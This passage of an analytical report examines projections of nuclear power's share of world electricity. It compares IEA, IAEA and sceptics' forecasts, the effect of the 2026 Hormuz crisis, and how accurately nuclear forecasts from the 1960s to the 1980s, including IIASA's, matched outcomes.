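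Some of the model's inputs favour nuclear and others don't. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) uses a cost of capital of 8–9% for nuclear, coal and gas plants, compared with 4–7% for large solar farms and onshore wind. The higher rate makes nuclear power much more expensive because construction makes up most of a reactor's cost. But for new reactor designs, the IEA uses "nth-of-a-kind" construction costs, meaning the cost once builders have gained experience from earlier projects, so it assumes substantial savings that the industry has yet to achieve. The World Nuclear Association's other complaint, that modellers assume almost no cost reductions for reactors, therefore doesn't fit this model well.

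### How policies enter the scenarios

The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model Documentation* (2025) sets out the rules for its Current Policies scenario. If a measure already in force aims for a range of outcomes, the IEA assumes the lower end. It also assumes that expiring policies will not be renewed, and it takes a cautious view of how quickly new technologies spread.

Stated Policies also draws on official strategies such as national plans for the power sector, but the modellers don't assume that a country will meet these plans in full or on time. They first consider whether the market, infrastructure and available finance would allow it. In this scenario, temporary policies continue at a similar pace after their end dates. The modellers don't assume in either scenario that governments will achieve aspirational goals, so the pledge to triple nuclear capacity doesn't automatically change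 the projections.

### World Energy Outlook 2026

The IEA published its latest outlook in November 2026. World Nuclear News reports these capacities, which are in gross gigawatts:

| Scenario | 2024 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | 420 | 583 | 825 |
| Stated Policies | 420 | 592 | 886 |
| Net Zero | 420 | 734 | 1,203 |

Nuclear capacity in Current Policies and Stated Policies differs by only 9 GW in 2035. Reactors take so long to plan and build that a policy still under discussion in 2026 can do little to change the fleet by then. By 2050 the difference is still just 61 GW. Capacity roughly doubles in both scenarios and nearly triples in Net Zero.

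The IEA now projects that nuclear power could grow faster than electricity demand, which would raise its share from about 9%. In the Stated Policies scenario of the previous year's outlook, nuclear generation grew by 40% by 2035 but its share stayed around 9%, according to *Nuclear Growing, But Share Stagnates* in the newsletter of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Renewables grew from a third of electricity to two-thirds by 2050 in the same scenario, but fission could hold its share because solar and wind mainly displaced fossil fuels.

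Any gain in fission's share is likely to be small. According to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, the new outlook shows the world's electricity use nearly doubling by 2050. Nuclear capacity grows to 1.96 times its 2024 level in the Current Policies scenario and 2.11 times in the Stated Policies scenario. If demand exactly doubled and reactors ran as much as they do now, fission's share would stay at about 9% in the first scenario and reach about 9.5% in the second.

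The previous edition's generation totals lead to a similar result. It put electricity generation in 2050 at 58,100 TWh in Stated Policies and 80,200 TWh in Net Zero. At the average reactor capacity factor in its Net Zero scenario, about 73%, 886 GW would provide nearly 10% of the Stated Policies total, and 1,203 GW would provide just under 10% of the Net Zero total. Net Zero has 317 GW more nuclear capacity but also a larger electricity supply, so the nuclear share is about the same. The previous edition's own Net Zero scenario had 1,079 GW producing 6,853 TWh, or 8.5% of the total.

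Any rise in fission's share of electricity would probably come after 2030, because the IEA's five-year forecast has electricity demand growing faster than nuclear generation until then. China's nuclear growth is an exception. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that the IEA expects the country to bring almost 30 GW of reactors into service between 2026 and 2030 and to increase its nuclear generation by nearly 6% a year.

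### The Hormuz crisis

The IEA attributes much of its new view of nuclear power to the 2026 energy crisis. The United States and Israel launched a war on Iran on 28 February, which disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil and gas. By the time of the November outlook, the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas from the region.

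Governments responded by looking for more suppliers, favouring energy they could produce at home and trying to electrify their economies faster. Many confirmed or strengthened plans for nuclear power or extended the lives of reactors, and some are reconsidering restrictions on it. The IEA compares this with the 1970s and expects the crisis to reinforce a comeback that had already begun. Nearly 90 GW of reactors were under construction by mid-2026, the most for over 35 years, and more than 50 countries had nuclear plans or targets. Electrification and data centres were also increasing demand for firm power. Much of the upward revision in nuclear generation is in China and the United States.

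The crisis is better evidence of interest in reactors than of a larger share for fission, though it is reasonable to expect some effect on the share. Oil produces only about 3% of the world's electricity, so reactors can replace very little of it directly. They can replace gas, which supplies just over 20%, and power electric replacements for the cars and heating systems that now burn oil and gas. But this electrification also increases total generation, which lowers fission's share unless nuclear output grows as fast. The IEA expects renewables, led by solar, to benefit from the move to domestic energy as well. Developers can build a solar farm much faster than a reactor, and the quickest nuclear response is to keep existing plants open.

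The IEA added two cases to its usual scenarios because of the crisis. The Additional Response Case includes measures that governments are considering but have not formally proposed. The IEA uses the Low Hormuz Case to examine whether the world could manage without shipments through the strait. Fatih Birol, the agency's director, sees no credible way for the energy world to return to how it was. Political support for nuclear power may not last as long as that change, because the reactors that governments are now discussing will need it for a decade or more.

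### Where the two agencies disagree

The IEA reports gross capacity, while the IAEA reports net capacity, which is about 5% lower. In net terms, the 886 GW in the IEA's Stated Policies scenario becomes about 840 GW, almost exactly halfway between the IAEA's low and high cases. The IEA's Net Zero scenario, at about 1,150 GW net, is above the high case.

The IEA and IAEA forecasts differ more at the low end. The IEA's Current Policies scenario reaches about 785 GW net, nearly 145 GW more than the IAEA's low case, although both assume little change in policy. Only the IEA appears to count idle reactors, most of them Japanese, but this explains at most about 20 GW of the difference.

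Much of the rest is probably a matter of judgement. The World Nuclear Association produces the scenarios in its nuclear fuel market report using methods it considers very similar to the IAEA's. Its middle scenario, which largely reflects current policies and utilities' plans, reaches 746 GW in 2040. The IAEA's low case, on broadly the same assumptions, is 28% lower. The gap between the association's upper scenario and the IAEA's high case is also 28%. The association treats differences between forecasters as a sign of how subjective these projections are.

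The agencies also disagree about how much electricity a reactor will produce. In the IAEA's 2025 projections, reactors run at over 90% of full power on average in 2050, compared with about 73% in the IEA's 2025 Net Zero scenario. Wind and solar provide more than 70% of the electricity in the IEA scenario, so reactors have to reduce their output when it is sunny or windy. Reactors that make hydrogen or supply heat to factories would also send less electricity to the grid.

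If reactors ran at the IEA's figure of 73% of capacity, the capacity that the IAEA's latest projections give for 2050 would supply about 6.5% of electricity in the low case and 10.5% in the high case, based on the IAEA's 2025 demand path. At the IAEA's own operating rates, the shares would be about 8% and 13%. The IAEA's projections don't quite reach net zero, so reactors might not have to cut output for wind and solar as often. They would still have to run well above the present average of about 83% to produce what the IAEA expects.

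## The view that fission's share will keep falling

Even in the IAEA's low case, nuclear capacity grows by 70% between 2025 and 2050. Sceptics of the industry doubt that it will grow much at all. They look at how many reactors are started, finished and closed, and give little weight to governments' stated goals. If they are right about capacity, fission's share of electricity is bound to fall. When world generation grows by 3% a year, a fleet of constant size loses about a quarter of its share in ten years.

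Their main source is the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, coordinated by Mycle Schneider, an independent consultant in Paris. Eighteen authors contributed to the 596-page September 2026 edition, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026). Renew Extra's *Gap between renewables and nuclear widens* (2026) quotes the report's verdict of "stagnation at best" on recent trends in the industry.

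### Startups and closures since 2006

The sceptics' case begins with a count of reactors. These are the Status Report's figures, as given by Alt (2026), in *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, a German summary:

| | Startups, 2006–2025 | Closures, 2006–2025 | Under construction, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 53 | 0 | 37 |
| Rest of the world | 51 | 106 | 36 |
| World | 104 | 106 | 73 |

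Outside China, the fleet shrank by 55 reactors and almost 31 GW. In 2025, nuclear generation rose by 7.6% in China and fell by 0.2% everywhere else. Four reactors started up that year, two of them in China, and seven closed. Two more, both in China, started up in the first half of 2026, and none closed.

Counting reactors makes the recent record look worse than it was, because new reactors are usually much bigger than the ones that close. Three of the seven reactors closed in 2025 were Russian units with a combined capacity of 33 MW. Green, who campaigns against nuclear power for Friends of the Earth, calls the net loss of one reactor over 18 months "sobering". Operating capacity nevertheless reached a record 375 GW by mid-2026, though that was only 2% above its 2006 level.

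Even in China, fission's share of electricity fell in 2022, 2023 and 2024, to 4.5%, because other sources grew faster, though a jump in nuclear output in 2025 may have ended the decline. In the first eleven months of 2025, China added about 275 GW of solar capacity, over a hundred times the capacity of its two new reactors. Capacity comparisons like this, which sceptics favour, overstate solar's lead, because a gigawatt of reactors generates about seven times as much electricity as a gigawatt of solar panels. The Status Report corrects for this and puts the lead at about 15 to 1.

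In a Salzburg lecture, *Stand und Perspektiven der Atomindustrie*, Schneider (2025) expects the nuclear industry's "slow decline" to continue, partly because of how reactors are made compared with solar cells. A reactor takes 5 to 10 years to build on site, in a series of perhaps ten. One factory can make two billion solar cells a year, so manufacturers can improve their product many times while a single reactor is being built. Schneider concludes that faster technical change puts anything with a long lead time at a disadvantage.

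### Plans that have not become reactors

Governments can change a law much faster than anyone can change a reactor fleet. Couture and van de Wiel (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Renaissance* that Belgium's parliament scrapped its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. Three Belgian reactors still closed that year, two of them after the vote. Taiwan also closed its last reactor in May 2025 and has since taken steps that could reverse its phase-out.

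Couture and van de Wiel, of the consultancy E3 Analytics, argue a position in their slides rather than forecast a share. They note that web searches for "nuclear renaissance" are at their highest since Google's records began in 2004, and that earlier waves of enthusiasm had little effect. This is a reason to ignore enthusiasm when forecasting, but it doesn't show that the present plans will fail.

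The tripling pledge has also led to little construction in the countries that promoted it. For the United States, Britain and France, it would mean about 330 GW of additional capacity, on top of replacements for reactors that close. In *The state of nuclear power in 2026*, the economist Quiggin (2026) counts one final investment decision resulting from the pledge by June 2026, for two reactors at Sizewell C in England. France had chosen three sites for six reactors but hadn't committed the money. This count is weaker evidence against the pledge as a whole, because Canada and Hungary, which also signed it, have begun building reactors, and China, which signed in 2026, began nine in 2025.

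The gap between plans and construction is particularly wide for small modular reactors. On a loose definition of the term, two plants are operating and five more, with a combined capacity of less than 1 GW, are under construction. Even the low case in the IAEA's 2026 projections, the first to run to 2060, projects about 120 GW of these reactors by then.

Even reactors already under construction tend to be finished late. At the start of 2025, the industry expected 13 reactors to start up that year, and four did. In 2024, it expected 14, and seven started up. Sceptics therefore discount official completion dates as well as targets.

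### The Status Report's projection to 2030

*The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025* (Schneider, Hazemann and colleagues, 2026) projects the nuclear fleet to 2030 from the reactors under construction and the ages of those operating. It assumes that builders finish on schedule, that reactors with an approved lifetime extension run to the end of it, that those with an announced early closing date close then, and that all others close after 40 years.

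On these assumptions, 104 reactors close between 2025 and 2030. One new reactor had started up in the first half of 2025, and 59 of the 63 then under construction were due to start by 2030. That leaves a shortfall of 44 reactors, or 26 GW. To fill it, the industry would have to start an average of 17.3 reactors a year, compared with 6.9 a year over the previous decade. Startups exceed closures in 2026, but there are more closures than startups after that, and closures increase sharply in 2030.

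Schneider and colleagues don't expect all these closures to happen. They think owners will probably apply to run at least half of the 104 reactors past 2030, and that regulators will probably agree. In that case, the fleet would grow instead of shrinking. The 63 reactors had a combined capacity of 65 GW, so 60 startups of the same average size would add about 62 GW. Given the 26 GW shortfall, the 104 closures must remove about 88 GW, so half of them would remove about 44 GW.

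The next table starts from 369 GW and varies both assumptions. The shares are based on reactors running as much as they did in 2025 and on the IAEA's projection of 36,602 TWh of world generation in 2030. On the same basis, the share in 2025 was 8.4%.

| New capacity finished by 2030 | Expected closures that happen | Capacity in 2030 | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 343 GW | 6.9% |
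| All | Half | 387 GW | 7.7% |
| Half | All | 312 GW | 6.3% |
| Half | Half | 356 GW | 7.1% |

The rows in which half of the closures happen are more realistic, given what the authors expect. The assumption that only half of the new capacity gets finished is probably too pessimistic, because many reactors that miss their planned start date start up a year or two later. But fission's share falls in every row, even the one where capacity grows.

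The low case in the IAEA's 2025 edition has 425 GW in 2030 and a share of 8.5%. It is conservative about national targets, but it relies on many lifetime extensions. To reach 425 GW from the Status Report's 369 GW, builders would have to finish everything on time and owners would have to close almost nothing, unless many of Japan's idle reactors restarted.

### Carrying the count to 2035

The Status Report's projection stops at 2030, but its method can be extended a little further. World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) gives the industry's own schedule, in which the reactors under construction add 54 GW by 2030 and another 28 GW by 2035. The total is 82 GW gross, or about 78 GW net.

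The reactors now under construction would add 78 GW to the 375 GW operating in mid-2026, bringing the total to 453 GW if no reactor closed for nine years. The IAEA's demand path implies world generation of roughly 41,200 TWh in 2035. Fission would supply 8.1% of that, slightly below its 2025 share.

Some reactors will close. Closures of 50 GW, slightly more than half of the capacity that would close by 2030 under the Status Report's rules, would lower the share to 7.2%, and closures of 100 GW would lower it to 6.3%.

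Reactors not yet under construction could make up part of the loss. Construction began on about 12 GW in 2025. If that pace continued until the end of 2029 and all of those reactors were running by 2035, they would add 42 GW. With 50 GW of closures, the share would then be 7.9%. Keeping it at 8.4% would take 69 GW of such reactors, or about 20 GW of construction starts a year from now on.

These results depend heavily on how many reactors close and how fast electricity demand grows. If owners closed almost no reactors and construction starts kept their 2025 pace, fission's share could reach 8.8% in 2035. Slower growth in demand would also keep the share higher. A modest fall is still more likely, because holding the share steady would require either on-time construction and very few closures, or a much faster rate of new starts within the next three or four years.

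### Other outlooks with a flat or falling share

The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of business and finance leaders, is more optimistic about capacity than the sceptics but expects no gain in share. Its October 2026 assessment, reprinted in part in nuclear-news' *Nuclear energy could double by 2050* (2026), gives a range of about 550 to 1,000 GW in 2050 and a share of about 10%. The commission thinks solar and wind are cheaper than nuclear in most countries and small modular reactors are one to two decades away from wide use. Even to reach its central estimate of 750 GW, builders would have to complete 15 to 25 GW a year, up from an average of 5 GW over the past 20 years. Investment would have to rise from around $50 billion to $200 billion a year.

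The 10% looks too high for much of that range. The commission expects electricity demand to grow two- to threefold. If generation only doubled from its 2025 level, and reactors ran as they do now, 750 GW would supply about 8.6% of it and 550 GW about 6.3%. The share would reach 10% only if capacity were near the top of the range or demand grew more slowly than the commission expects.

The lowest figure from an official body is 347 GW in 2050, from the Nuclear Energy Agency's (NEA) Low scenario, in which the recent momentum fails, as Balkan Green Energy News reports. At the 2025 capacity factor, 347 GW would generate about 2,540 TWh, or 4% of the electricity the IAEA projects for 2050. That would be less than half of today's share, even though the fleet would be only slightly smaller. The NEA attaches no probability to this outcome, so the scenario is a warning about what could happen if policies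 lapse rather than a forecast of decline.

Fission's share also falls in the low case of the IAEA's 2025 projections, to 7.2% in 2050. That case supports the sceptics' conclusion about share, but not their view that capacity will stagnate.

### What a count of construction sites leaves out

Reactor construction is picking up. According to the Status Report, builders began 12 reactors in 2025 and eight more in the first half of 2026. In mid-2026, 73 reactors were under construction, ten more than a year earlier and the most since 1987. Green concedes that if this continues, the industry can expect "sluggish growth" instead of stagnation. That is consistent with Green's prediction of a falling share, because electricity supply would still grow faster.

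The age of the fleet is weaker evidence of decline than it first appears. The 29 reactors that closed between 2021 and 2025 had an average age of 44.2 years, and the average American reactor is already older than that. But this average covers only reactors that closed, some of them because governments had decided to phase out nuclear power, so it is a poor guide to how long the others can run. The World Nuclear Association finds no general loss of performance in reactors over 40 years old. Owners are also getting longer extensions. Sizewell B in England was due to close in 2035 but will now run until 2055, according to *Nuclear plants to stay open longer as new builds hit by delays* (Millard, 2026). Its owners agreed only after the government guaranteed a price for its electricity, so extensions of this kind depend on public support as well as engineering.

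The method's biggest weakness is that it can't include reactors nobody has ordered. In early 2006, it would have missed almost all of the 53 reactors that China has started up since, because their construction had not yet begun. It can also count reactors that are never finished. Developers have since abandoned six of the 69 reactors that were under construction in 2013.

A forward count is most useful for the next five to ten years, because most new reactors that will run by then are already under construction or about to be. After about 2035 it becomes uninformative. In the January 2026 timetable for meeting national targets from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, the share of needed capacity with no identified project behind it rises from about 10% for 2026–2030 to 29% for 2031–2035 and 81% for 2046–2050. Those later reactors may never be built, but the fact that construction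 hasn't started is not evidence either way. A sceptic who forecasts a falling share in 2050 therefore has to argue from cost, competition or the industry's past record.

Sceptics and agencies agree about most of the recent facts. In 2022 and 2023 the IAEA moved closer to the Status Report's way of counting by reclassifying 23 idle Japanese reactors and four Indian ones as suspended. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that new reactors added 3 GW in 2025 and closures removed 3 GW, a slightly worse result than the Status Report's, and that 94% of the reactors begun over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. *Global highlights for 2025*, from the industry's World Nuclear Association, attributes the long fall in share to total electricity supply growing faster than nuclear output.

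Neither side expects much change before 2030, since the IEA's five-year forecast also shows nuclear generation growing more slowly than electricity demand. They disagree about the 2030s, when the agencies expect construction to spread well beyond China and Russia. Most reactors that supply power by 2035 will have to be under construction by 2030, so the number of construction starts in other countries over the next four years will be an early test of that expectation.

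## Forecasts made from the 1950s to the early 1980s, against outcomes

Any forecast for 2050 depends heavily on judgement, as did those made in the 1950s, and enough time has passed to check the early ones. Most of the figures published between the late 1960s and the early 1980s were far too high. The first detailed official forecast was slightly too low.

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the period's most famous prediction when he told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He gave no price or date and didn't name a technology, so the remark hardly counts as a forecast, although people often quote it as the industry's promise about the cost of its reactors. In the same passage he looked forward to an end to famine and to much longer lives. A year later, American speakers at a conference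 on atomic energy in Geneva expected nuclear electricity to cost enough to justify metering, at 1.1 to 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### The record

In March 1962 President Kennedy asked for a "new and hard look" at nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission responded with *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), which projected 5 GW of American nuclear capacity in 1970 and 40 GW in 1980. Both figures were too low. In 1967, after utilities had begun ordering reactors in large numbers, the commission raised its projection for 1980 to between 120 and 170 GW.

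A 1975 article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* compared forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980 made at different dates. The forecasts almost quadrupled between 1962 and 1970, then fell by 30% by 1974, even though fossil fuels were becoming much more expensive. The article concluded that the forecasts depended on how optimistic the forecaster was and when the forecast was made.

The IAEA's 1974 forecast of world nuclear capacity is usually quoted as 4,450 GW by 2000. By 1977 the agency had cut its estimate of the market in developing countries to about half the 1974 figure, partly because of the recession. In 1980 it published world totals of 1,030 to 1,650 GW for 2000, taken from the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a large intergovernmental study. An IAEA article from the early 1980s reports that Japan aimed for 53 GW by 1990.

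The ratio in the next table is the forecast divided by the outcome, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high. The American figures for 1970 and 1974 are estimates calculated from the *Bulletin*'s percentages, starting from 40 GW.

| Forecast | For | Forecast, GW | Outcome, GW | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission, 1962 | US, 1970 | 5 | 7 | 0.7 |
| US Atomic Energy Commission, 1962 | US, 1980 | 40 | 52 | 0.8 |
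| US Atomic Energy Commission, 1967 | US, 1980 | 120–170 | 52 | 2.3–3.3 |
| US forecast of 1970 | US, 1980 | about 150 | 52 | 2.9 |
| US forecast of 1974 | US, 1980 | about 105 | 52 | 2.0 |
| IAEA, 1974 | World, 2000 | 4,450 | 350 | 12.7 |
| Fuel Cycle Evaluation, 1980 | World, 1985 | 289–353 | 250 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Fuel Cycle Evaluation, 1980 | World, 2000 | 1,030–1,650 | 350 | 2.9–4.7 |
| Japanese government, early 1980s | Japan, 1990 | 53 | 31 | 1.7 |

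The Fuel Cycle Evaluation's forecast for 1985 was only moderately wrong, because construction had already begun on most of the reactors that would be running by then. Its forecasts for 2000 depended on orders that utilities had yet to place, and even the lowest was almost three times the actual figure. A chart in IAEA (1989) shows the agency's low estimates from 1980, 1982 and 1984, each lower than the one before but still too high.

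### How forecasters reached their figures

Forecasters usually began with electricity demand, which in industrial countries had doubled about every ten years since the Second World War. In France it rose from 72 TWh in 1960 to 140 TWh in 1970. PEON, a commission that advised the French government on nuclear power, expected this growth to continue. A table compiled by Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear policy, gives PEON's 1964 forecast as 150 TWh for 1970 and 290 TWh for 1980. The 1970 figure was close, but actual use in 1980 was 249 TWh, and it grew by only 40% in the following decade.

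Forecasters then assumed what share of new power plants would be nuclear. These two steps give roughly the IAEA's 4,450 GW. The world had roughly 1,500 GW of power plants of all kinds in 1974. Doubling every ten years would have brought that to about 9,000 GW by 2000. If half of that were nuclear, nuclear capacity would have been 4,500 GW.

A share that large seemed reasonable because reactors looked cheap. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold American utilities complete plants at fixed prices, starting with Oyster Creek in New Jersey. The prices were competitive with coal, but the manufacturers had set them to win customers and lost heavily on the contracts, so the prices were poor evidence of what a reactor cost to build.

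Thousands of gigawatts of ordinary reactors would have used up the known cheap uranium within decades. Forecasters expected breeder reactors to solve this. A breeder turns the common form of uranium, which ordinary reactors mostly waste, into plutonium fuel and can produce more fuel than it uses. An IAEA article from the early 1970s correctly forecast no commercial breakthrough for breeders before 1985, but long-range studies still projected that they would spread quickly after 2000. The breeders running today have a combined capacity of a few gigawatts at most.

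### Dividing the error into its parts

The Fuel Cycle Evaluation gives total electric capacity as well as nuclear capacity, so errors about demand can be separated from errors about reactors. The table compares the midpoints of the Evaluation's ranges with approximate outcomes. Capacity additions are net of closures.

| | Expected | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All power plants in 2000 | 5,715 GW | 3,400 GW | 1.7 |
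| Nuclear share of capacity in 2000 | 23% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Nuclear capacity in 2000 | 1,340 GW | 350 GW | 3.8 |
| All capacity added, 1980–2000 | 3,765 GW | 1,450 GW | 2.6 |
| Nuclear share of added capacity | 32% | 15% | 2.2 |
| Nuclear capacity added | 1,205 GW | 215 GW | 5.6 |

The forecasts greatly overestimated both demand and nuclear's share of new capacity. The world had 350 GW of reactors in 2000. It would have had about 600 GW if only the demand forecast had been too high, and about 690 GW if only the forecast of nuclear's share had been too high.

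The forecast of fission's share was less wrong than the forecast of its capacity, because slower growth in demand reduced both the total and the number of reactors. This is a reason to trust forecasts of share somewhat more than forecasts of gigawatts, provided the same people estimated both the number of reactors and total demand. The errors no longer offset each other if an optimistic reactor count is combined with someone else's modest demand figure.

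In 1980 the United States had about 98 GW less nuclear capacity than forecasters had expected in 1970. Roughly half of the missing capacity was delayed and had arrived by 1990, while the rest was never built. The 1990 total of about 100 GW was close to the 1974 forecast for 1980. A review in the trade magazine *Power Engineering*, *What happened to the nuclear plant program in 1975*, found that schedules had slipped less in 1975 than in 1974, "but not comfortably less", and that every year of delay made a plant more expensive.

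American utilities cancelled 138 reactors that were planned or under construction, according to Global Chance. At about 1.1 GW each, these would have added some 150 GW of capacity, more than the whole American fleet has today. Rising construction costs and the stricter rules that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island contributed to the cancellations. The IAEA's 1989 article puts much of the blame for cancellations and delays on slow growth in electricity use, so treating cancellations as a separate cause would partly count the demand error twice.

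Countries did not always build fewer reactors when demand fell short of forecasts. In 1973, PEON forecast that French electricity use would reach 400 TWh in 1985 and 750 TWh in 2000, but actual use was 303 and 430 TWh. France still completed most of its reactors and ended up with more capacity than it needed, which Global Chance says held back energy saving and renewables. Overestimating demand therefore gave France a higher nuclear share than it would otherwise have had. In the United States, where individual utilities had to pay for each plant, the same mistake led to cancellations.

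### *Energy in a Finite World*

The most ambitious forecasting study of the period came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, which was founded in 1972 with members from both sides of the Cold War. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries worked on its energy study between 1973 and 1980. Its leader was Wolf Häfele, a physicist who had run West Germany's breeder reactor programme.

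The study divided the world into seven regions and balanced energy supply with demand in each up to 2030. Its high scenario assumed average economic growth of 3.4% a year and its low scenario 2.4%, both with a population of 8 billion in 2030. *A Global and Long-Range Picture of Energy Developments* (Hafele, 1980) gives the results in terawatt-years, each equal to 8,760 TWh or 31.5 exajoules. The reactor figures include all the heat the reactors produce.

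| | 1975 | 2000, low | 2000, high | 2030, low | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (light-water) reactors | 0.12 | 1.27 | 1.70 | 1.89 | 3.21 |
| Breeder reactors | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3.28 | 4.88 |
| All primary energy | 8.21 | 13.59 | 16.84 | 22.39 | 35.65 |
| Fission's share | 1.5% | 9.5% | 10.3% | 23.1% | 22.7% |

Fission would thus supply nearly a quarter of the world's primary energy in 2030, from about 3,000 GW of reactors in the low scenario and 4,800 GW in the high one. Hafele calls this a medium scale and estimates that a worldwide effort could install at most 10,000 GW by then.

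Expected oil shortages were an important reason for the high nuclear share. In the scenarios, the world turned more than half of its coal into liquid fuel by 2030 to make up for scarce oil. That left less coal for power stations, so reactors had to supply much of the electricity. Solar power could not compete because the study held solar's cost constant for 50 years at about twice that of nuclear power.

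The study's executive summary, *Energy in a Finite World* (McDonald, 1981), says the scenarios were "in no sense" predictions. They assumed a future without major surprises and left out most social and political limits on energy supply. But Schrattenholzer, a member of the modelling team, recalls in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1992) that the designers saw a 50% chance that world energy demand would end up between the low and high scenarios. Schrattenholzer argues that scenarios meant to describe plausible developments should be judged by how close they come to what happens.

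By that standard, the low scenario did very well on total energy. Its forecast of 22.4 terawatt-years in 2030 looks close, since the world used roughly 650 exajoules, or 20.6 terawatt-years, in 2024. But its nuclear figures were much too high. Reactors produced about 0.85 terawatt-years of heat in 2000, while the low scenario forecast 1.29 and the high one 1.74. The IAEA's 2025 projections for 2030 imply about 1.1, which would make the low scenario nearly five times too high and the high scenario more than seven times. Fission's share of primary energy was about 4.5% in 2024. The low scenario's error was almost entirely in fission's share, unlike the error in the Fuel Cycle Evaluation.

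The institute's own research on how new energy sources had replaced old ones since the nineteenth century could have prevented its overestimate of nuclear power. That research found that a new source took about 100 years to win half of the world market. Schrattenholzer points out that nuclear power grew faster around 1970 than any source in that record, which should have been a warning. In a new scenario in 1983, the team drastically lowered its figures for nuclear power and raised those for natural gas.

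### Keepin's critique and the institute's reply

The study used three computer models. One estimated demand from what people would use energy for, another (called MESSAGE) chose the cheapest supply within set limits, and the third calculated the investment required. IIASA's published diagrams showed results passing repeatedly between the models until they agreed. But *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) found that the investment model's results never went back into the demand model, and that the team fixed most of the important quantities in advance.

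Keepin then tried to reproduce the energy supply results with a hand calculator. For electricity this took three steps:

1. Rank the sources by the study's assumed cost per kilowatt-year, in 1975 dollars: $85 for hydropower, $136 for light-water reactors, $143 for breeders and $152–154 for coal.
2. Use as much of the cheapest source as its limit allows, then move to the next.
3. Stop when supply meets the demand that the study had projected.

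For the region containing Western Europe and Japan, this matched the high scenario's electricity supply exactly until 2010 and closely after that. The limits on reactors came from a simple formula:

new capacity in this period = γ × new capacity in the previous period + g

Here γ is a growth factor greater than one and g is a starting amount. Once a technology's start date had passed, the formula allowed it to grow exponentially. The breeder's rapid expansion therefore followed from γ, g and the start date, all of which the modellers had chosen.

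The breeder also had to be cheaper than its competitors. Under the model's assumptions, the cheapest uranium would run out in 2005, raising the cost of a light-water reactor's electricity from $136 to $146. At $143, the breeder was then only about 2% cheaper in this region, but breeders were built in the model as fast as the formula allowed. In the low scenario for Latin America, raising the cheap share of the region's uranium from 1.6% to 8.7% was enough to eliminate breeders before 2031.

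In the low scenario, fission supplied 77% of electricity in the United States and Canada in 2030. Keepin calculated that raising nuclear costs by 16% and the limit on coal mining by 7% would cut that share to zero. Keepin concluded that the supply projections were "opinion, rather than credible scientific analysis".

Keepin published the critique, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), in *Policy Sciences*. In the same volume, the sociologist Brian Wynne wrote about the institutional setting in which IIASA had produced its results. According to Schrattenholzer, the two critics mainly complained that the scenarios were the team's own assumptions, barely processed and therefore biased.

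Hafele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, replied that Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the models, which was to keep a huge set of figures consistent so that, for example, two regions didn't plan to burn the same barrel of oil. They argued that a model that minimizes cost will always switch abruptly when one source becomes slightly cheaper than another, and that its results look obvious once someone has worked out the limits, which had taken years of research. They also defended the small cost gap between breeders and ordinary reactors, arguing that uranium would not have lasted much beyond 2030 without breeders.

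They then ran Keepin's North American test on the actual model. With nuclear costs 16% higher and the coal limit 7% higher, fission's output in 2030 fell from 491 to 160 gigawatt-years. They also found a mistake in Keepin's version. The 7% referred to the total coal mined over the whole period, but Keepin's limit for 2030 was almost 40% above the original. Even with that much coal, nuclear output was 17 gigawatt-years.

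The reply was right about the coal limit and the zero. But its own run supports Keepin's main point, since a modest 16% increase in costs removed two-thirds of North America's nuclear output. Keepin cites an IAEA review showing that by 1982 the real costs of both nuclear and coal-fired electricity had more than doubled from the study's values, and that nuclear investment costs had risen faster in most countries. The United States and Canada now produce about 100 gigawatt-years of nuclear electricity a year, much closer to the 160 in the rerun than to the original 491.

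Results that closely follow their inputs can be accurate if the inputs are good, and IIASA's figures for population and total energy in the low scenario have held up well. The nuclear figures were wrong because the modellers assumed that costs would stay constant, breeders would arrive on time and construction would grow exponentially, and the computer model did not test these assumptions.

### Forecasters who expected less

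The best-known dissenter was Amory Lovins, an American physicist who later took part in IIASA's energy programme. In a 1976 *Foreign Affairs* essay, he described a "soft path" for the United States based on efficiency and small-scale renewable energy, with no nuclear power. On this path, total US energy use would be about 100 exajoules in 2000, far below most official forecasts. Actual use was about 104 exajoules, so the ratio of forecast to outcome was 0.96.

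Lovins did much worse on where the energy would come from. On his soft path, renewable sources would supply about a third of it by 2000, but they actually supplied less than a tenth. Fission supplied about 8% of the country's energy and a fifth of its electricity, compared with nothing on the soft path. Like IIASA's scenarios, the soft path was not a failed prediction, because Lovins was describing a choice the country could make. But judged by the same standard as those scenarios, it was similarly good on total demand and poor on the sources he cared about most.

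Other forecasts underestimated demand. IIASA's own study included a lightly documented case in which world energy use per person stayed constant. Total use in that case was about 16 terawatt-years in 2030, but actual use has already passed 20. Schrattenholzer also checked a 1988 book by José Goldemberg and colleagues, who were among the few IIASA critics to publish their own figures. Their scenario, which was also a description of what they thought desirable, projected 7.9 billion tonnes of oil equivalent (about 330 exajoules) for 2020. The world had exceeded that by 1990.

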